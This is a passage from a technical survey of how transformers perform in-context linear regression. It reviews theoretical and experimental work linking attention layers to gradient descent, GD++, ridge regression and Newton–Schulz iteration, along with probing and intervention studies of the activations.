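The proof starts from the fact that ridge regression is the best possible predictor on these prompts. The layer's prediction is linear in the query, so the layer has an effective weight vector. The training loss equals a constant plus the mean squared distance between this vector and the ridge weights. The effective vector always has the form AGu, where G is the sum of the outer products of the context tokens with themselves, and the matrix A and the vector u contain the trained weights. No choice of A and u can produce the matrix inverse in the ridge formula.

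Mahankali and colleagues show that replacing the ridge weights with (η/n)Xᵀy changes the loss only by a constant. This holds because two symmetries give both targets the same average product with everything the layer can output. Flipping the sign of all labels leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, which removes half of the terms. Rotating the inputs also leaves it unchanged, so the remaining averages are multiples of the identity matrix, and a single number η makes them equal. The loss is therefore a constant plus the mean squared distance between AGu and (η/n)Xᵀy, and this distance is zero exactly when the layer takes the gradient step.

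Training finds gradient descent here because it is the closest a single layer can come to ridge regression, though it isn't very close. Without noise, the best gradient step on n examples in d dimensions has (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) times the squared error of predicting zero. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions, this is 52%, whereas least squares would recover the regression weights exactly.

The same paper extends the result to labels from a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random Gaussian weights, provided the function's distribution stays the same when the inputs are rotated or its sign is flipped. The best layer still takes one gradient step on the linear regression loss, though the step size may differ. Finding this step in a trained layer is therefore not evidence that the training problems were linear.

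### How the step depends on the data

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step. Ahn and colleagues derive it for noiseless labels, inputs with covariance Λ and standard Gaussian regression weights. The matrix that multiplies the gradient is Γ⁻¹, where

Γ = (1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr Λ/n) I

and tr Λ is the sum of the eigenvalues of Λ. A short calculation explains the formula. Let Ŝ = XᵀX/n. A step with multiplier a turns the true weights w into aŜw, so the best a in each direction balances the average of Ŝ, which should bring the estimate up to w, against the average of Ŝ², which measures how much the estimate varies between prompts. The first average is Λ and the second is ΛΓ, and their ratio is Γ⁻¹.

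For two dimensions with variances 1 and 4, the multipliers are:

| Examples per training prompt | Variance 1 | Variance 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 3.7 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The preconditioner approaches the inverse covariance as prompts get longer. When prompts are short, the trace term shortens all the steps and makes them more alike. Ahn and colleagues compare this term to a regularizer whose strength depends on the sample size. The preconditioner also depends on the distribution of the regression weights. Mahankali and colleagues prove that if the weights have covariance Λ⁻¹ instead of I, the preconditioner is exactly proportional to Λ⁻¹ at every prompt length, because a change of coordinates then makes both inputs and weights standard Gaussian.

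Ahn and colleagues also analyze a layer with ReLU attention, assuming in addition that the last row of the key–query product is zero. For standard Gaussian inputs, the best key–query matrix is again a multiple of the identity, but the layer runs a different algorithm. ReLU drops every example with a negative score, about half of them, so the layer no longer takes a gradient step on all the examples. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions, it leaves 70% of the squared error, compared with 52% for linear attention.

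### Reaching the minimum by training

The loss is not convex, because the prediction depends on a product of two trained matrices. If both are zero, so is the gradient, and training never starts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training nevertheless reaches the minimum under the following conditions:

- The training loss is an average over infinitely many noiseless prompts, and training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
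- In the value–projection product, only the entry that copies labels starts nonzero, with a value σ₀.
- The key–query product starts as σ₀ΘΘᵀ in the block that acts on the inputs and zero elsewhere. Θ can be almost any matrix, scaled so that ΘΘᵀ has Frobenius norm 1.
- The scale satisfies σ₀²‖Γ‖√d < 2, where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. For standard inputs with n = d = 10, σ₀ must be below 0.55.

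From this starting point, the key–query product converges to a multiple of Γ⁻¹, and only the label entry of the value–projection product remains nonzero. The two matrices stay balanced in size throughout training, a technique borrowed from the theory of deep linear networks. Zhang and colleagues leave open what happens from other starting points.

They also compute the error when training prompts have N examples and test prompts have M. If we ignore factors that depend on the dimension and covariance, the error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by an amount of order 1/M + 1/N². The 1/N² term remains however long the test prompt is, because the learned step size is suited to prompts of length N. For example, after training with N = d = 10, the layer's prediction on an infinitely long, noiseless prompt would be 10/21 of the correct value.

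### Comparing trained and constructed weights

Von Oswald and colleagues made the comparison experimentally before these proofs existed. Their prompts had 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, and every training step used 2,048 new prompts. The control was their own construction, whose only free parameter is the step size. They chose the step size with a line search over 10,000 prompts, then compared the trained layer with the constructed one on 10,000 others.

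The two layers were compared on their predictions and on the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query. Because both predictions are linear in the query, these derivatives are the regression weights that each layer has in effect computed. After a few thousand training steps, the two layers had the same loss, the cosine similarity of their regression weights was almost 1, and the differences between their predictions and between their regression weights were close to zero across five training runs.

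Next they compared the network weights. To correct for the free scale factor between the two matrix products, they divided the key–query product by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the value–projection product by the same number. They then averaged the trained and constructed matrices entry by entry. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers. Averaging two networks that compute the same function in different ways generally produces a network that performs badly, so this is evidence that the weights agree. Plots of the rescaled matrices also show the agreement.

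In hindsight, the result had to come out this way if training succeeded. The symmetry argument of Mahankali and colleagues requires only that the input distribution stay the same when coordinates change sign or order, not under all rotations, so it covers the uniform inputs used here. The experiment also shows that ordinary training with the Adam optimizer finds the minimum from small random weights. The layer came close to the construction even when trained repeatedly on the same 128 prompts. Some runs made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped, probably because they started near the point where the gradient vanishes. Adding a second attention head removed these delays.

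Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer for a single application, but they also applied it repeatedly. The trained and constructed layers both diverged, because a step size that is best on average for one step is too large for some prompts. When the researchers scaled both layers' updates by 0.75, the two losses fell in the same way over 50 applications.

The match with gradient descent is worse with standard components. One softmax head could not reach the loss of a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, apparently because the unwanted off-diagonal entries of their key–query matrices had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, leaving a diagonal matrix as in the construction. Layer normalization before the attention also raised the loss and made the match worse.

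### Several layers

Plain gradient descent no longer describes what the trained network does when it has two or more layers. Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a network that applies one layer twice. It had a lower loss than two steps of gradient descent, and its effective regression weights moved away from those of gradient descent during training. GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs, matched the network almost perfectly after they tuned its step size η and input coefficient γ. Averaging the trained weights with the GD++ weights again left the loss unchanged.

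A network with five separate layers also matched GD++ when GD++ had its own η and γ for each layer, ten fitted numbers in total. But averaging the weights raised the loss in most runs. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to scale factors that can move between layers, which their correction does not handle. Their evidence for five layers is therefore about the predictions, and whether the weights agree was still an open question in 2023.

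In two-layer networks trained with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples per prompt, the fitted values of γ were 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029. γ falls as the eigenvalues of XᵀX grow, which is necessary for the transformation to improve the conditioning. Multiplying each γ by the largest eigenvalue reported for that prompt length gives values between 0.5 and 0.82, compared with 1/3 in Vladymyrov and colleagues' proof that GD++ converges at second order. (The reported eigenvalues are too small for inputs between −1 and 1, but fit inputs between −½ and ½.) The trained networks shrink the directions with large eigenvalues more than the proof allows. This makes sense because training minimizes average error, while the proof has to cover the worst prompt.

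Theory for several layers is much weaker than for one. Ahn and colleagues obtain three results, all of which fix many of the weights at zero in advance:

- For two layers that update only the labels, with symmetric preconditioners and standard Gaussian data, some diagonal preconditioners achieve the lowest loss. This is gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate.
- For any number of such layers, inputs with covariance Σ and regression weights with covariance Σ⁻¹, the preconditioners proportional to Σ⁻¹ include points where the gradient of the loss is as small as desired.
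- If the layers may also transform the inputs, the same holds for preconditioners proportional to Σ⁻¹ combined with input transformations proportional to the identity. For Σ = I this is GD++.

A point where the gradient vanishes need not be a minimum, and Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several such points. Their experiments suggest that training reaches the ones they analyze. They trained three-layer networks in 5 dimensions on inputs whose variances ranged from 0.0625 to 1. The loss fell almost to zero and the preconditioners approached multiples of Σ⁻¹, while their distance from multiples of the identity stayed constant, which rules out plain gradient descent. When the layers could transform the inputs, the preconditioners grew from layer to layer, which fits the lengthening steps of GD++. However, the zero blocks were built into these networks, so the experiments don't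 show that training would have found them.

GD++ stops being a good description of trained networks when the level of label noise varies between prompts. In 2024, Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on such prompts. Networks with unrestricted weights did better than networks restricted to GD++, which cannot measure the noise. The unrestricted networks also matched or beat several versions of ridge regression, including one that estimates the noise from the residuals of a least-squares fit. Networks with diagonal weight blocks did nearly as well as unrestricted ones. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as gradient descent with momentum and a rescaling that depends on the noise. A network trained without noise may therefore look like GD++ only because GD++ is enough for its task.

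### Looped networks

Applying one layer L times reduces the number of trained weights and makes proofs about training easier. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues study a looped linear transformer of this kind in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (2024). They fix the part of the layer that writes to the labels and train only the preconditioner A. They prove that the best A makes the network perform L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and that gradient flow approaches this A even though the loss is not convex.

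It is less clear from this analysis how much the loops help. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) points out that the analysis only guarantees a loss below about d^(5/2)·L·4ᴸ/√n. A single gradient step achieves about d²/n, which is smaller for all values of d, n and L. With d = 10 and two loops, and ignoring constants, the guarantee is better than always predicting zero only when the prompt has more than a million examples. This is a weakness of the bound, and trained looped networks may perform better.

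Huang and colleagues improve the bound for standard Gaussian inputs by estimating the high powers of XᵀX more tightly. Training can then reach a loss of about

(L²d·log²d / n)ᴸ,

so each extra loop can reduce the loss by a further factor if the prompt is long enough. For d = 10 and L = 2, the expression in brackets falls below 1 at about 200 examples, again ignoring constants.

### Many steps from one layer

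Huang and colleagues mainly study a different way of repeating a layer, a version of chain of thought. In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer and reads them back as part of the prompt. In their version, a single linear attention layer writes out successive estimates of the regression weights. It needs no query input because the task is to output the weight vector itself.

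Context examples are tokens (x, y, 0, 0), and an estimate w is a token (0, 0, w, 1). To update the last estimate, the layer gives example i the score xᵢᵀw − yᵢ, which is the current error on that example, and the value −ηxᵢ. Summing the products of score and value over the examples and dividing by n gives exactly one gradient step. (Von Oswald and colleagues' construction instead puts the error in the value and the inputs in the score.) The residual connection adds the step to w, and the layer appends the result to the prompt as a new token. On the two-point prompt with η = 0.5, it would append the estimates (0.25, 1), then (0.4375, 1), and so on towards (1, 1).

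Without intermediate tokens, the layer can again do no better than one gradient step with η = n/(n + d + 1). When the number of examples is about d, up to logarithmic factors, the squared error of the resulting weight vector grows with d. If the layer generates on the order of log d intermediate estimates, the error instead shrinks like a power of 1/d. These generated tokens replace the depth that multi-layer constructions need, and each one requires another forward pass.

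Huang and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds this solution from a starting point with most blocks at zero, one entry fixed, and the two remaining blocks symmetric with the same eigenvectors. Each eigenvector's pair of eigenvalues first moves almost independently towards its target. This leaves a small error in every direction, and they prove separately that these errors then shrink together exponentially.

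This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the layer is trained on prompts that already contain the correct gradient descent estimates w₁, w₂, …, and has to predict the next estimate from each one. Only the last target is the true weight vector. The layer therefore learns gradient descent by imitation, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' networks were trained only on the labels. After training, the layer has the harder task of continuing from its own estimates, where errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that they don't, and that the layer can take more steps than it was trained on.

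In an experiment with 20 examples in 10 dimensions, a layer with random starting weights converged to the constructed pattern in 750 training steps. Its loss was close to zero with 10 intermediate estimates and fell further with more, up to 40. Without intermediate estimates, the best possible layer would have a loss of 1.77, while always answering zero would give a loss of 5.

### An algorithm extracted from trained weights

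Lutz and colleagues went further than fitting a known algorithm. They simplified the weights of their matrix-completion network until they could read off its update rule, which they call EAGLE. Each prompt is a 20 × 20 matrix

[A C; B D],

in which the 2 × 2 block D is set to zero and the network has to restore it. If the columns of A are inputs, B contains their labels, C the queries and D the missing answers, so linear regression is the case with one label and one query. The matrices have rank 10 and a condition number of around 1,000, and half of them contain some noise. The correct answer without noise is WC, where W = BA⁺ is the least-squares solution.

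The extraction had four steps:

1. They pruned the attention heads from eight to one per layer, which hardly changed the test error.
2. They set all entries of the two weight products to zero if they were smaller than 1.5 times the average size.
3. They grouped the remaining entries into a few shared values. The key–query product became a multiple of the identity on the first 18 columns and zero on the other two. The value–projection product became one multiple of the identity on the first 18 columns and another on the last two. This leaves three numbers per layer.
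4. They compared these numbers across layers and found that the resulting step sizes were close to η/‖A‖² and γ/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A at that layer, η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9.

With ρ = 1/‖A‖², the rule is

A ← A − ηρ·AAᵀA, B ← B − ηρ·BAᵀA,

C ← C − γρ·AAᵀC, D ← D − γρ·BAᵀC.

The updates to A and B preserve B = WA at every layer while improving the conditioning of A. The other two updates shrink C towards zero and add to D whatever they subtract from C, multiplied by −W. When C reaches zero, D equals −W times the initial value of C, which is the correct answer with its sign reversed.

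Lutz and colleagues identify this as von Oswald and colleagues' GD++ update, but GD++ uses one constant for the inputs A and C and another for the labels B and D, while EAGLE uses one for A and B and another for C and D. They differ because the network of Lutz and colleagues treats the rows of the matrix as tokens instead of the columns, so EAGLE is exactly GD++ on the transposed matrix, with the labels and queries exchanged. With the same two constants, both give the same prediction after every layer, because they multiply the same functions of AᵀA in a different order. Only the activations differ, because GD++ turns the labels into residuals while EAGLE shrinks the queries.

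To test the rule, they ran it alongside the trained network and compared the whole matrix after each of the four layers. The mean squared difference per entry, averaged over ten training runs, was largest after the second layer, at 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, and was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after the fourth. The square root of the largest value is about 0.023, or roughly 7% of a typical entry of the original matrix. The rule therefore follows the network closely through all its layers, but the difference is not negligible compared with the network's own mean squared error on the missing block, which was about 10⁻³.

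Lutz and colleagues repeated the experiment under two restrictions. When they split the data between several heads, as if each were a separate machine, every head ran the same rule on its own part and passed on only its updates to C and D. When they limited the rank of the weight matrices to 5, the network applied the rule to a version of A and B compressed by what looked like a random projection. The differences between rule and network were smaller in both cases, at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ respectively.

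The fourth extraction step is the largest simplification. The rule divides by each matrix's own norm, but a network with fixed weights cannot, so its step sizes are constants that suit the largest norm in a training batch of 1,024 matrices. With η = 1 and the matrix's own norm, the first update would set the largest singular value of A to zero. Later layers could then not correct the prediction in the corresponding direction, and it would stay at 1.9 times the right value. The trained network avoids this on most matrices because their norms are below the maximum. Lutz and colleagues trace occasional spikes in the training loss to matrices with unusually large norms, which fits this account.

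The convergence proof sets η = 1/3 and γ = 1 and uses each matrix's own norm. The guarantee of second-order convergence and the speed comparisons on matrices with hundreds of rows therefore apply to the cleaned-up algorithm, not to the four-layer network it was based on.

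## How closely standard transformers match least squares and ridge regression

Softmax, feed-forward layers and layer normalization make a standard transformer's trained weights much harder to compare with a construction than those of a linear-attention model. Researchers have therefore studied the network's predictions first, then searched its activations for quantities that a regression algorithm would compute.

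### Linear regression in 20 dimensions

In 2022, Garg and colleagues trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, from random weights. The network had 12 layers with 8 heads each, tokens of width 256, and 9.5 million weights. They trained it for 500,000 steps, with 64 new prompts per step. The regression problems started simple and gradually became harder, which made training much faster.

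They compared the network with three predictors. The first, least squares, is optimal here because the regression weights are Gaussian and the labels have no noise. The second, nearest neighbours, averages the labels of the examples closest to the query. The third estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, which is the same as taking one gradient descent step from zero with step size 1 on the average loss.

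The table gives squared errors divided by 20, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The last row comes from the formula (d + 1)/n for standard Gaussian inputs, not from the experiment.

| Predictor | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0 |
| Trained transformer | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Average of yᵢxᵢ | 1.05 | 0.53 |

With 20 or more examples, least squares recovers w exactly, so the network's error is also its squared distance from the least-squares prediction. An error of 0.02 means the network's prediction is off by about 14% of the size of a typical label, and 0.0006 means about 2.4%. Twenty examples in 20 dimensions are the hardest case numerically, because the condition number of XᵀX is typically in the thousands, compared with around 30 for 40 examples. With fewer than 20 examples, no method can recover w, and the network's error is close to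 that of least squares.

The network can't be looking up weight vectors from its training. It was trained on 32 million of them, but even the best one for a given prompt would leave an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different weight vectors, the best of which would leave an error of about 0.5. That network's error was still similar to the original's.

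They also held the examples fixed and varied the query. For a linear predictor, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query is the weight vector. The transformer's derivative pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the least-squares solution. When the query moved along random lines through the origin, the predictions were also about the right size, as long as the query was not much longer than those in training.

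### Two measures of agreement

In the same year, Akyürek and colleagues asked which known algorithm a trained network's predictions resemble most, and defined two measures of resemblance. The squared prediction difference is the measure described earlier. For predictors f and g, it is

SPD(f, g) = E (f(x_query) − g(x_query))².

The implicit linear weight difference compares weight vectors instead. A transformer doesn't output a weight vector, so Akyürek and colleagues keep the examples fixed, collect the network's predictions for many queries x′ᵢ, and find the linear function that fits them best:

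ŵ_f = argmin_w Σᵢ (f(x′ᵢ) − wᵀx′ᵢ)².

The measure is the average of ‖ŵ_f − ŵ_g‖² over random sets of examples.

On the two-point prompt, one gradient step of size 0.4 agrees with least squares at the query (1, 1) but not at (1, 0). Their weight vectors, (0.4, 1.6) and (1, 1), have a squared difference of 0.72. The average squared difference between their predictions depends on the queries. It is also 0.72 for standard Gaussian queries, but it would be 0 if all queries lay along the direction (1, 1), making the two methods look identical.

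Akyürek and colleagues use standard Gaussian queries, for which the two measures always coincide if both predictors are linear in the query. If a network's prediction isn't linear, only the prediction difference includes the nonlinear part. In an appendix, they report that their network is not purely linear in the query when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and becomes more linear as examples are added. Least squares and ridge regression are linear in the query for any number of examples, so the network must compute something slightly different from both.

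### Agreement with the best possible predictor

For the main comparison, Akyürek and colleagues tried many depths, widths and numbers of heads, and kept the network with the lowest validation loss. It had 16 layers, 4 heads and a width of 512. The prompts contained 40 examples in 8 dimensions, with standard Gaussian inputs and weights. The candidate algorithms were:

- least squares and ridge regression
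- one gradient step on all the examples together
- one pass of gradient descent through the examples, one at a time
- averages of the labels of the three nearest examples.

Without noise, the network was closest to least squares. Both measures of the difference, divided by the dimension, were below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. This was also true with fewer than 8 examples, when many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly and the network agreed with the shortest one.

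Akyürek and colleagues then added noise of variance σ² to the labels and drew the regression weights with variance τ². They compared the network with ridge regression on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, where the penalty matters most. The penalty that made ridge regression match the network most closely rose with the noise, and in every setting it was the Bayes-optimal one, λ = σ²/τ².

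As noted earlier, any well-trained network should show this agreement. If f* is the best possible predictor, the squared error of any other predictor f splits into two parts:

E (f − y)² = E (f* − y)² + E (f − f*)².

The last term is the squared prediction difference between f and f*. So on the training distribution, a network's distance from ridge regression with the right penalty equals its loss minus the minimum loss. A value below 0.01 means that training succeeded, but any method with the same loss would have the same value. For example, some of Hagiwara's small networks had nearly the same error although they used layer normalization in very different ways.

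Networks trained on other distributions tend to approximate the predictors that are optimal for those distributions. When only 3 of the 20 regression weights were nonzero, Garg and colleagues' network beat least squares and did about as well as the Lasso, a method that favours weight vectors with many zeros. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found that transformers trained on sparse problems can beat both least squares and ridge regression when examples are scarce. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), networks changed from regression on all D dimensions to regression on only the r dimensions that mattered. For functions drawn from a Gaussian process, the optimal predictor is kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on transformed inputs. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration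 for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (2026) found that GPT-2-style networks trained on such functions approach this predictor.

Even in ordinary linear regression, ridge regression is optimal only if the weight vectors come from a Gaussian distribution. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) gives the optimum for training prompts that use only M different weight vectors, all equally likely. It is an average of these vectors, in which w⁽ⁱ⁾ has a weight proportional to

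exp(−‖y − Xw⁽ⁱ⁾‖²/2σ²).

Suppose the only possible weight vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and σ² = 1. On the two-point prompt, (1, 1) fits perfectly and (1, 0) has a squared error of 4, so they receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The prediction at the query (1, 1) is then 1.88, compared with 1.3 for ridge regression with λ = 1.

### Networks with fewer layers

A shallow network does not reach the minimum loss, so its predictions could give more evidence of its method. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks of different depths on noiseless prompts and compared them with the same candidates, again with fewer examples than dimensions. Networks with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, although even that match was poor. Those with 2 to 4 layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with 8 or more were closest to least squares. Changing the width instead of the depth gave a similar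 progression.

The results for 2 to 4 layers are the most interesting, because ridge regression is not optimal for noiseless labels. But "closest" depends on the list of candidates, which contained no algorithm that takes several steps on all the examples. Suppose a network performs exactly three gradient steps of size 0.2 on the two-point prompt. Its weights are then (0.488, 0.992), and the candidates compare with it as follows:

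| Candidate | Weights | Squared weight difference |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, best-fitting step size | (0.262, 1.048) | 0.054 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.037 |
| Least squares | (1, 1) | 0.262 |

Ridge regression matches the predictions of the network in this example most closely, even though the network runs gradient descent. A few gradient steps recover the weights well in directions where XᵀX has large eigenvalues and leave them too small in the others, much as a ridge penalty does. Other iterative methods, such as GD++ or Newton–Schulz iteration, can have the same effect if they stop early, so a network with 2 to 4 layers could be running any of them. Comparing each layer with the successive steps of an algorithm is a better way to tell these methods apart.

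Akyürek and colleagues call the changes with depth algorithmic phase transitions. However, the closest-matching algorithm has to switch abruptly at some depth even if the predictions improve gradually. Ridge regression also approaches least squares smoothly as λ goes to zero, so the boundary between these two depends partly on which values of λ are included in the comparison.

One layer probably matches poorly because inputs and labels are in alternating tokens, which makes a gradient step difficult in the first attention layer. He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) put each input and its label in a single token and trained one layer of softmax attention without a feed-forward part. With one head, the layer learned to average the labels, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query, but with two or more heads it came close to a gradient step.

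He and colleagues could read the mechanism from the weights. The heads split into two groups whose key–query matrices are nearly multiples of the identity, with similar sizes but opposite signs. The weights with which the heads contribute to the prediction sum to about zero. As explained earlier, softmax attention with small scores outputs the average label plus a small term that is linear in the scores. This term has the opposite sign in a negative head, so subtracting one head's output from the other's removes the average label and leaves a multiple of

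(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀx_query.

This is a gradient step from zero with the average input x̄ subtracted from every input. He and colleagues call it debiased gradient descent. On the two-point prompt it predicts 0.25 at the query (1, 1), while an ordinary gradient step with η = 1 on the average loss predicts 2.5. The gap is large because the average of the two example inputs is far from zero. With 40 examples from a distribution centred on zero, as in one of He and colleagues' experiments, the gap is usually much smaller.

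Nobody has given a similarly complete account of the weights of Akyürek and colleagues' 16-layer network. The comparisons of predictions show only that trained networks give nearly the same answers as the ridge regression estimator. Later summaries can suggest more, as when *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the work as showing that transformers can learn to implement the estimator.

### Probing for intermediate quantities

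Akyürek and colleagues looked for evidence of the method itself by probing a network trained on 4-dimensional problems. They froze its weights and trained probes to recover Xᵀy and the least-squares weight vector from the activations, with a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe averages the activations over the token positions, using learned position weights that are the same for all prompts, and then applies either a linear map or a two-layer neural network.

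Neither Xᵀy nor the weight vector was readable from the input layer. Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12, which is the order in which the gradient descent and ridge regression constructions would produce them. With up to four examples, the probes relied mainly on the token of the latest label. With more, they drew evenly on the labels after the fourth. The two-layer probes did better than the linear ones, so the network does not simply store the two quantities as entries of a token, which is how the constructions store them.

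A powerful probe might calculate these quantities itself from examples that are still present in the activations. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second network on prompts whose weight vector was always (1, 1, 1, 1), so it never had to learn from the examples. When they probed this network in the same way on prompts with random weight vectors, the errors were much larger, so the probes don't work equally well on every trained transformer. But the control network doesn't need to keep information about the labels, while any network that solves regression must keep and combine it. We therefore can't tell from this control how much of the remaining calculation a two-layer probe does itself.

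Even if the network has calculated a quantity, it may not use it to make its prediction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains one way this happens with linear probes fitted by least squares. Suppose the activations vary very little in some direction, but this small variation is correlated with the target. Least squares can give that direction a large coefficient and decode the target well, yet changing the activations along it may have almost no effect on the output. The paper found this in a small transformer and in the language model Llama-2-7B. Ridge regression probes worked better under intervention when the penalty was chosen for this purpose. The penalty discourages large coefficients, so the probe has to rely on directions in which the activations vary more.

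The layers where a probe can read a quantity are also not always the layers where the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the tokens that show the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations changed the answer. In the last layers, probes read the count accurately, but replacing the same tokens' activations had no effect. Likewise, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relies on most have little influence on the model's output. So although Xᵀy and the weight vector become easy to read at layers 7 and 12, the network may calculate or use them at other layers.

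### Changing the activations

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) directly tested which activations a regression network uses. The networks have 16 layers with 2 heads each and a width of 128. The prompts are 6-dimensional, with label noise of variance 0.25.

Yan and colleagues first trained a network on only three weight vectors, for which the optimal predictor is the weighted average described above. For each one, they averaged the activations over many prompts to obtain a "task vector", a direction that represents that regression problem inside the network. On new prompts, the activations were close to a mixture of the three task vectors, in proportions that closely followed the optimal weights. They then replaced this mixture with a random one. If the network bases its prediction on the mixture, its output should move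 to the same mixture of the three regression functions. The output's typical distance from that target fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The mixture therefore affects the prediction but does not fully determine it, since 1.1 is still a substantial error when a typical label has a size of about 2.5.

A second experiment concerns weight vectors that the network has never seen, for which it can't rely on stored task vectors. The training prompts used three common weight vectors 90% of the time and many rare ones otherwise. In each layer, Yan and colleagues searched for the two-dimensional subspace of the activations that mattered most for prompts with rare weight vectors, excluding directions that encode the three common vectors or the current token. They then subtracted twice the activations' component in this subspace, which reverses the component instead of removing it.

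The table shows how much this raised the loss in layers 9 to 12. A value of 100% means that the network lost everything it had gained from the examples.

| Activations changed | Common weight vectors | New weight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace of the three task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Subspace found by the search | 3% | 85% |
| Random two-dimensional subspace | not given | 2% |

The network thus handles familiar and new weight vectors in largely separate parts of its activations. (The paper's layer-by-layer results put the 85% higher, at about 130–175%, without explaining the difference.)

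To find out what the second subspace contains, Yan and colleagues tried to predict its two coordinates from quantities that ridge regression would compute. In layer 12, the ridge prediction ŵᵀx_query explained 83% of the coordinates' variance. The ridge weights ŵ explained almost nothing in any layer. Two dimensions are too few for all six entries of ŵ, but if the subspace had contained even two of them, ŵ would have explained much of the variance.

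This is causal evidence that the network uses something close to the ridge prediction several layers before its output. It is weaker evidence about how the network arrives at that prediction, because every accurate network has to form one at some point. It also doesn't contradict the earlier probes. Yan and colleagues read the activations at the input tokens, where the network predicts the next label, while Akyürek and colleagues found the weight vector w at the label tokens. A network could calculate w at the label tokens and multiply it by the query at the next input token. One could test this by changing the decoded weight vector at the label tokens by some Δw and checking whether the next prediction changes by Δwᵀx_query, but neither group did so.

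## Comparing layers with iterations of gradient descent and Newton's method

If a network runs an iterative algorithm with a fixed number of steps per layer, its predictions after each layer should follow the algorithm's successive estimates. Fu and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and concluded that a standard transformer resembles Newton's method much more than gradient descent.

### A prediction from every layer

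Fu and colleagues' main network has the same architecture and training as that of Garg and colleagues. It has 12 layers with 8 heads each and takes up to 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. Such a network normally makes its prediction by applying a linear readout, uᵀh + v, to the query token's activations h after the last layer. Fu and colleagues froze all other weights and trained a new readout for each layer, which gave them 12 predictors to compare with the steps of an algorithm.

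They used two measures of similarity. The first compares errors. For each predictor f, the errors at all positions of a prompt form a vector,

e_f = (f(x₂) − y₂, …, f(xₙ₊₁) − yₙ₊₁),

and the similarity of two predictors is the average cosine of the angle between their error vectors. The second measure compares regression weights. As Akyürek and colleagues do, it fits a linear function to each predictor's answers for many queries. It then takes the cosine between the fitted weight vectors and averages over the number of examples.

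For each layer, Fu and colleagues looked for the number of algorithm steps that gives the most similar result. This number should rise by a constant amount per layer if the network and the algorithm converge at the same rate, and grow exponentially if the network is exponentially faster. They tested the method on known algorithms and found a straight line when they compared Newton–Schulz with itself and an exponential curve when they compared gradient descent with Newton–Schulz.

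Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. On the two-point prompt, one Newton–Schulz step gives the weights (0.64, 0.64) and least squares gives (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 1, even though the Newton–Schulz predictions are 36% too small. Fu and colleagues report making the same observations with ordinary distances.

### Three iterations per layer

The table gives the best-matching number of steps for the middle layers, with the similarity of errors in brackets. Where several numbers tie, it gives the range.

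| Layer | Newton–Schulz | Gradient descent | Conjugate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.870) | 1 (0.937) |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) | 2 (0.923) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 50 (0.905) | 4 (0.930) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 50 (0.946) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 250 (0.974) | 12–18 (0.982) |
| 8 | 16–19 (0.988) | 400 or more (0.982) | 24–34 (0.990) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900 or more (0.986) | 37 or more (0.994) |

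From layer 3 to layer 9, the network advances by about three Newton–Schulz iterations per layer. After that the count levels off, because both the network and Newton's method have nearly reached the least-squares solution. Comparing by similarity of weights gives almost the same counts. The gradient descent column is coarse because this comparison includes only every fiftieth step. The number of gradient descent steps that matches each layer grows roughly exponentially with depth.

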